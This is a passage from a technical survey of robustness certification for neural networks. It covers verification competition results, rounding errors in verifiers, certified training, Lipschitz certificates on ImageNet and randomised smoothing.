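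| Two vision transformers on CIFAR-10 | Softmax, products; feed-forward activation not stated | 3,072 values, 1/255 each | 200 | 125 | 0 | 75 |

The time limit was 100 seconds per case on the last three benchmarks. On VGG-16, the six hours allow 20 minutes per case if divided equally.

These percentages are not certified accuracies. For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, the benchmark's designers removed images that plain CROWN could certify, so the remaining cases are harder than average. But they also used CROWN bounds to train the networks, which makes them easier to certify. The larger CIFAR-100 network is almost a standard ResNet-18, so the results show that verifiers can handle realistic depth when a network is trained this way, but not whether they could handle a ResNet-18 with ordinary training.

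The transformers are tiny, with two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. They use batch normalisation instead of layer normalisation, which removes the division described in the previous section. The benchmark excludes images that plain CROWN could certify and those for which an attack succeeded. It developed from Shi and colleagues' work on small transformers with ReLU, so it too is weak evidence about GELU.

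The other tools that give deterministic proofs did worse than α,β-CROWN on all four benchmarks. NeuralSAT decided 153 TinyImageNet cases, compared with 175 for α,β-CROWN. PyRAT proved 83 of the transformer cases.

### A large network is not a large perturbation

Certifying VGG-16 against a one-pixel change is a small problem, even though the network is large. The change varies only three input values and can affect at most 576 of the 3.2 million neurons in the first layer. By the seventh convolutional layer, it can reach about 25,600 neurons, which is 3% of that layer. All other neurons keep fixed values and need no relaxation. A verifier can even use forward mode, because each neuron needs only three coefficients instead of 150,528.

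If all pixels can change, every neuron's interval widens. The VGG-16 benchmark includes such cases, and α,β-CROWN proved 17 of the 18 properties, so it probably certified some of these cases. But the benchmark's description gives no radius, so the result doesn't show whether VGG-16 can be certified at 1/255. Without a GPU, nnenum, which is designed for ReLU networks, proved 14 properties and PyRAT proved 13. This suggests that many of the 18 are easy for a network of this size.

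The same distinction applies to other benchmarks. One set of image-generating networks has up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs, so a verifier can split the input region directly. Three tools decided all 21 of its cases. The largest input in the competition, with 1.2 million values, belongs to a Collins Aerospace network with only 1.8 million parameters. Both tools that solved its six cases did so by finding counterexamples, so none of them was certified.

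### The largest certified networks with other activations

The table lists the largest certified networks with nonlinear functions other than ReLU, taken from the 2025 competition and the studies in earlier sections. The competition reports these functions by benchmark rather than by network, so its largest networks may contain few sigmoids.

| Network | Nonlinear functions | Size | What can change | Result |
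|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database and video streaming networks | ReLU, sigmoid | Up to 37 million parameters | 1 to 308 inputs | 194 of 194 proved |
| Power grid networks | ReLU, sigmoid, sine, cosine, squares | Up to 680,000 parameters | 22 to 402 inputs | 58 of 69 proved, 5 refuted |
| Digit classifier with an image generator | ReLU, sigmoid | Up to 855,000 parameters | Generator settings, for a fixed image | 65 of 72 proved, 7 refuted |
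| Small YOLO object detector | ReLU, sigmoid | Not stated separately | Image of 8,112 values | 61 of 72 proved |
| Steering network (Müller and colleagues) | ReLU, tanh | 107,032 neurons | Camera image, 2/255 per value | Certified range of 16.5 degrees on average |
| Text transformer (Liu and colleagues) | ReLU, softmax, products | About 9 million weights | One word's vector, 512 values | Certified radius varies by sentence |
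| Fully connected CIFAR-10 network (Zhang and colleagues) | tanh or arctan | 6 layers of 2,048 neurons | 3,072 values | Average radius of 0.14/255 |
| Convolutional CIFAR-10 network (Kern and colleagues) | GELU | 5,376 neurons | 3,072 values, 1/255 each | 21 of 100 images |

Only the last two networks use a curved activation in every hidden layer. The GELU network has the more useful radius, but VGG-16 has about 2,500 times as many neurons.

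The property certified for YOLO is weaker than the one certified for a classifier. It holds if at least one predicted box still identifies the object with enough confidence. The steering result bounds the output to a range of 16.5 degrees, which may be too wide to be useful.

The competition also includes binarised traffic-sign networks, whose activation function returns only the sign of its input. These networks have 905,000 to 1.8 million parameters. α,β-CROWN, the only tool to score on them, found counterexamples in 43 of 45 cases and proved none of the properties.

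### Rounding errors

The bounds in this and earlier sections assume exact arithmetic, but verifiers use floating-point numbers. In 32-bit arithmetic, each operation can introduce a relative error of up to about 0.00000006. One such error is harmless, but the last step of linear bound propagation adds up 150,528 products for an ImageNet image, so the errors can accumulate.

If a program adds the terms one by one, the worst-case error is about 0.9% of the sum of their absolute values. If that sum is 100 and the computed lower bound on the margin is 0.5, the worst-case error is 0.9, so the computation doesn't prove that the margin is positive. Actual errors are usually far smaller because they partly cancel, but a proof has to cover the worst case. In 64-bit arithmetic, the worst-case error in this example would be less than 0.00000001.

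A verifier can keep its bounds valid despite rounding error by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. Processors support this for addition, multiplication and division. ReLU needs only a comparison, which is exact.

Curved activations need more care because software libraries approximate the exponential, tanh and the error function (which appears in GELU), and the last digits can differ between libraries and processors. An upper line that touches tanh at a point d uses the computed value of tanh(d). If this value is slightly too low, the line passes below the true curve and the bound is unsound. Raising the line by the library's largest possible error fixes this, but requires knowing that error.

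Some formulas make the problem worse. GELU is often computed as

y(1 + erf(y/√2))/2.

At y = −5, the error function is so close to −1 that adding 1 removes most of the accurate digits. In 32-bit arithmetic, the result is wrong by about 4%, even with the best possible value of the error function. The absolute error is only about 0.00000006, so a small safety margin covers it. Exponentials can also overflow. In 32-bit arithmetic, e^89 is too large to represent, so a transformer verifier with loose bounds on its attention scores may get infinity instead of a usable bound.

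### Which tools guard against rounding?

PyRAT is the clearest case among the competition's leading tools. Its developers say that it supports sigmoid and softmax and is sound under floating-point arithmetic. This guarantee applies to CPU computation, according to the description that Ladner and colleagues reproduce. PyRAT competed on a CPU-only machine in 2025 but on one with a GPU in 2026, so the guarantee may not cover all its 2026 results.

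DeepPoly and GPUPoly also account for rounding by storing each coefficient as a small interval. α,β-CROWN lets users choose between 32-bit and 64-bit numbers. Using 64 bits makes rounding errors much smaller but doesn't by itself bound them. ACT, which came tenth in 2026, runs the network on sampled inputs and checks that the results lie within its computed bounds, which can expose an error but cannot rule one out.

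In 2025, the organisers found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another, so they published two rankings, one with no tolerance and one that accepted counterexamples within 0.000001 of violating the property.

The choice of tolerance changed the ranking on CIFAR-100. With no tolerance, NNV won the benchmark with 190 proved cases out of 200, while α,β-CROWN got credit for counterexamples in 29, so at least 19 cases earned points both as proved and as refuted. With the small tolerance, NNV received 19 penalties and fell to last place on this benchmark. With the same tolerance, α,β-CROWN had the best score on all 16 regular benchmarks. For larger networks, NNV's developers recommend one of its methods that gives only probabilistic guarantees, so the 190 results may not be proofs in the sense used here.

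Scores on the soundness benchmark changed in the same way. All 50 of its cases have planted counterexamples, yet NeuralSAT reported 12 proofs and CORA reported 18. All 30 reported proofs earned points under the strict ranking but were penalised under the tolerant one.

For 2026, the organisers specified one reference program for checking counterexamples. The input must satisfy the property's conditions exactly. If the output misses a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the counterexample can't be used to penalise another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference program also rounds, so its output may differ from the exact arithmetic that many verifiers assume. If the margin is small enough, a proof about the exact network may likewise fail for the rounded network that is deployed.

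These rules check counterexamples but not proofs. The organisers of the 2025 competition named a longer-term goal of requiring verifiers to output proofs that another program can check.

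## Can ImageNet models be certified without tight relaxations?

ImageNet models can be certified without tight relaxations, but only if researchers have designed, trained or wrapped them for the purpose. The largest such model has two billion parameters and a deterministic certificate for 41% of ImageNet test images, though only within a very small Euclidean distance.

### Change the verifier or change the network?

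One position is that verifiers should handle the networks people already use. A company running a GELU model needs a proof about that model, and retraining takes time and may change its behaviour in other ways. Networks trained to be certifiable are also less accurate. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) compares two networks of the same design, trained on ImageNet images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. The one trained only to resist attacks classified 40% of images correctly, and the one trained to be certifiable classified 28% correctly.

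The opposing position is that people should build or train networks so that bounds requiring little compute suffice, because better verifiers may never catch up with ordinary networks. De Palma's attack-trained CIFAR-10 network withstood attacks on 73% of images at a radius of 2/255, but a verifier with up to 600 seconds per image certified only 1.2% of the first 500. The verifier certified 17.4% on TinyImageNet and none of the first 500 images on downscaled ImageNet. *CTBENCH* (2024) reports a similar failure on MNIST, where attacks failed on 99% of images at a radius of 0.1 but a verifier certified none of the first ten within 1,000 seconds each.

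A simpler option is to replace the curved activation with ReLU and use existing tools, but this also requires retraining. It isn't enough either, because De Palma's networks already use ReLU. Anyone who has to retrain has a good reason to train for certifiability at the same time.

### Training with interval bounds

Ordinary training minimises a loss that is large when the correct class has a small or negative margin:

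loss = log(1 + the sum over wrong classes c of e^(−margin of c)).

Certified training replaces each margin in the loss with a proved lower bound over the whole region. The resulting loss is an upper bound on the loss at any input in the region, so reducing it pushes the proved margins above zero. These bounds usually come from interval arithmetic, which takes little compute and works with tanh or GELU as well as ReLU.

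Training on interval bounds alone costs a lot of accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, it gives a network with 67% accuracy and 56% certified accuracy. More recent methods therefore mix in the loss on attacked images. One of them, MTL-IBP, minimises

(1 − α) × (loss at an attacked image) + α × (interval loss).

De Palma used α = 0.004 for this method at a radius of 2/255 and 0.5 at 8/255, so a small share of interval loss can be enough. After training, a verifier certifies the images using tight relaxations and splitting. Tight relaxations are still useful, but the trained network is much easier to certify with them.

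Two methods from 2026 also use a teacher, a second network trained only to resist attacks. De Palma's CC-Dist trains the new network to match the teacher's internal values. AD-CERT, from Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, matches the teacher's output probabilities instead. These are their results, with the radius measured by the largest change to any pixel:

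| Images and radius | Method | Accuracy | Attack upper bound | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.2% | 68.4% | 65.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.7% | 36.7% | 35.8% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | AD-CERT | 40.1% | 31.1% | 28.2% |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64, 1/255 | CC-Dist | 28.6% | 18.4% | 14.1% |

In the first three rows, the verifier certified almost every image that the attack could not break. Better relaxations could add at most about three percentage points there. Most of the loss comes from training, which leaves the networks less accurate and less robust than their teachers.

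The last row has a wider gap, and the images have only 12,288 input values, a twelfth as many as full-size images. Verification still took about 12 days on one GPU. These results are for ReLU networks. De Palma reports that CC-Dist also works with another activation function, but only in a supplementary experiment.

### Why tighter relaxations can train worse networks

Tighter bounds should give a more accurate training signal, but in practice they often produce worse networks. Researchers call this the paradox of certified training. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, measured it on a small MNIST network at a radius of 0.1. They used the same strong verifier on every trained network, so the differences in certified accuracy come from training:

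| Relaxation used in training | Ordinary gradients | Smoothed loss (PGPE) | Smoothed loss (RGS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 91.2% | 87.0% | 90.5% |
| CROWN lines, interval pre-activation bounds | 88.8% | 90.2% | 90.7% |
| DeepPoly | 90.0% | 91.5% | 91.9% |

With ordinary gradients, the loosest relaxation gave the best network. Earlier work had traced this to the loss, which can jump, change steeply and have many poor local minima under tighter relaxations.

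Even one neuron can make the lower bound jump. Suppose the output is 1 + ReLU(x + w), with x between −1 and 1, and training adjusts w. If w is just below 0, the least-area rule uses the lower line z = 0, and the lower bound on the output is 1. If w is just above 0, the rule uses z = y, where y = x + w, and the bound drops to w, which is close to 0. The true minimum and the interval bound are both 1 in either case. Gradient descent follows the local slope, which doesn't reflect the jump.

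Gaussian loss smoothing replaces the loss at the current weights with its average over small random changes to them. In the example, if the changes to w have a standard deviation of 0.1, the averaged bound is about 0.54 at w = 0 and falls gradually instead of jumping. Balauca and colleagues prove that the smoothed loss is continuous and differentiable as long as the original doesn't grow too fast.

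The average takes too long to calculate exactly. PGPE estimates the average's slope by comparing the loss at 128 pairs of opposite weight changes. It needs no gradients, so it works even with relaxations that have none. RGS averages the gradients at two randomly shifted sets of weights. It is up to 40 times faster than PGPE, but it can miss the effect of a jump in the loss.

With either method, DeepPoly gave the best network in the table. On a network with 1.25 million weights, DeepPoly with RGS reached 59.3% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, compared with 56.4% for MTL-IBP. The networks that reached the 65% above are more than ten times larger, and DeepPoly is too slow to train them. Smoothing did not remove the paradox at larger radii. At 8/255, DeepPoly with PGPE reached 22.2% on a small network, while intervals with ordinary gradients reached 25.7%.

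The paradox might affect smooth activations less than ReLU. The jump in the example comes from ReLU's corner, whereas the least-area lines for tanh and GELU change continuously with the interval. Balauca and colleagues did not test this. Mao and colleagues suggest training with multi-neuron relaxations but leave a practical algorithm to future work.

### Certificates from a Lipschitz constant

A Lipschitz certificate needs no relaxation at all. Suppose that moving the image by some Euclidean distance moves the vector of class scores by at most L times that distance. Then L is a Lipschitz constant of the network. The difference between two scores changes by at most √2·L per unit of distance, because in the worst case one falls while the other rises equally fast. The answer therefore cannot change within the radius

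R = (top score − second-highest score) / (√2·L).

As Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, point out, this takes a single run of the network once L is known.

The simplest value for L is the Lipschitz product described earlier. It multiplies the spectral norms of the weight matrices by the steepest slope of each activation function, which is 1 for ReLU and tanh, 1/4 for sigmoid and about 1.13 for GELU. The product doesn't depend on anything else about the function's shape, so there are no tangent points to compute. Twelve GELU layers would multiply L by up to 4.3, but a designer can avoid this by scaling GELU down.

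Ignoring the activation's shape makes the bound loose. In the running example, the scores are tanh(x + 0.5) and tanh(x), and the margin at x = 0 is 0.462. The weights have spectral norm √2 and tanh has slope at most 1, so L = √2. This gives R = 0.23, whereas linear bounds certified the same network out to a distance of 1.

In a deep network with ordinary training, the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is usually so large that the certified radius R is too small to be useful. Researchers therefore build networks in which every layer has a constant of at most 1, often with orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve the length of a vector. They also train for large margins. Brau and colleagues compare two CIFAR-10 networks on one image. An ordinary ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2, but a perturbation of about 0.07 is enough to reduce it to zero. A Lipschitz-limited network has a certified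 radius of 0.24.

The method accepts any activation with limited slope, but the choice affects performance. ReLU discards negative values, which can shrink the differences that the margin depends on. Many of these networks instead sort their values in pairs or take absolute values, because neither operation reduces a vector's length. Transformers are harder to certify this way because standard attention has no Lipschitz constant that holds for all inputs. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

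### Lipschitz results on ImageNet

LiResNet gave the first useful deterministic certificates on ImageNet, according to *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (2023). The best result since then comes from Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*. Their network mixes neighbouring parts of the image by shifting values sideways instead of using convolutions. Training updates the orthogonal matrices directly, which makes much larger networks affordable. They compare it with LiResNet and with BRONet, a network from 2025, at a Euclidean radius of 36/255:

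| Network | Parameters | Accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 45.6% | 35.0% |
| BRONet | 86 million | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| BRONet, with generated training images | 86 million | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 55.9% | 40.3% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% |

LipNeXt was trained without generated images, and adding them might improve it further. But its certified accuracy is only half a percentage point higher than the best BRONet's, with more than 20 times as many parameters. The gain is larger at a radius of 1, for which Hu and colleagues trained separate networks. Certified accuracy at that radius rose from 14.2% for LiResNet to 22.4% for the largest LipNeXt, whose ordinary accuracy was 41.0%.

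These radii are small if the whole image changes. On a 224 by 224 pixel image, a Euclidean radius of 36/255 allows every value to change by only 0.09 brightness steps, and a radius of 1 allows 0.66 steps. The same certificates allow much larger changes to a few values, such as 36 steps to a single value at the smaller radius.

Software can also overstate the radius. A common method for computing the spectral norm approaches it from below, so stopping early makes L too small and R too large. Rounding in the deployed network is another risk. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, found counterexamples to certificates from a formally verified program that computes exactly. The paper also shows how to restore the guarantee by bounding the network's rounding error separately.

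### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing certifies a majority vote. It adds random noise to the image many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and returns the most common answer. The noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ for every input value. If the network gives the most likely answer with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B, the vote cannot change within the Euclidean radius

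R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.64.

Brau and colleagues explain the formula as another Lipschitz certificate. As the image moves, Φ⁻¹(p_A) and Φ⁻¹(p_B) each change by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, so the gap between them cannot close before the image has moved a distance R. The 1/σ limit comes from the noise alone, so it holds for any activation function or architecture, and even for classifiers that are not neural networks.

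Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a large network, so the method estimates it from samples. If all n noisy copies get the same answer, p_A is at least 0.001^(1/n) with 99.9% confidence. For σ = 0.5, this limits R to 1.23 with 1,000 copies, 1.60 with 10,000 and 1.91 with 100,000, so a hundred times more computation raises the largest possible radius by only 55%.

According to Hu and colleagues, smoothing usually requires thousands to tens of thousands of runs per image. Researchers therefore typically test it on 500 images, or 1% of the ImageNet validation set. Each certificate also has a small chance of being false, usually held below 0.1% per image.

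More noise allows a larger radius but hides more of the image. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues reduced this problem by cleaning each copy with a diffusion model, which is trained to remove noise from images, before passing it to an existing classifier. They certified 71% of ImageNet test images at a Euclidean radius of 0.5, 54% at 1 and 30% at 2. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) builds on this approach with an off-the-shelf transformer that has 88.6% accuracy on clean images.

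At a radius of 1, smoothing certifies more than twice as many images as LipNeXt, but with a weaker kind of guarantee. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2023) describes a similar gap and notes that nobody has shown it to be a fundamental limit of deterministic methods.

Other work tries to make smoothing faster or more flexible. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) replaces the single noise level with one that a trained estimator chooses. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certification almost ten times faster than standard smoothing on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It is faster because it calculates the effect of noise on a local linear approximation of the network. Its radius is therefore guaranteed only if the approximation error has a proved bound.

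### What each certificate covers

| Method | Usual region | Guarantee | What it certifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxation-based verifier | Largest pixel change | Deterministic | The network as it is |
| Certified training, then a verifier | Largest pixel change | Deterministic | A specially trained network |
| Lipschitz certificate | Euclidean distance | Deterministic | A specially built and trained network |
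| Randomised smoothing | Euclidean distance | Probabilistic | A vote over noisy copies |

Percentages for different regions do not show which method is better, but a certificate for one region can imply one for another. Changing every value in a 224 by 224 image by 1/255 moves the image a Euclidean distance of 1.52. A certificate at radius 2 covers all such changes, so the smoothing result of 30% also holds when each value changes by at most 1/255. The Lipschitz certificates do not cover all of these changes because their radius is only 1.

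Randomized smoothing can use an existing GELU model without retraining it, but the certificate applies only if the operator deploys the smoothed classifier, which takes a majority vote over the model's outputs on many noisy copies of each image. The certificate does not cover the original model run once per image. A deterministic proof for that model still requires a verifier that can bound GELU tightly enough.
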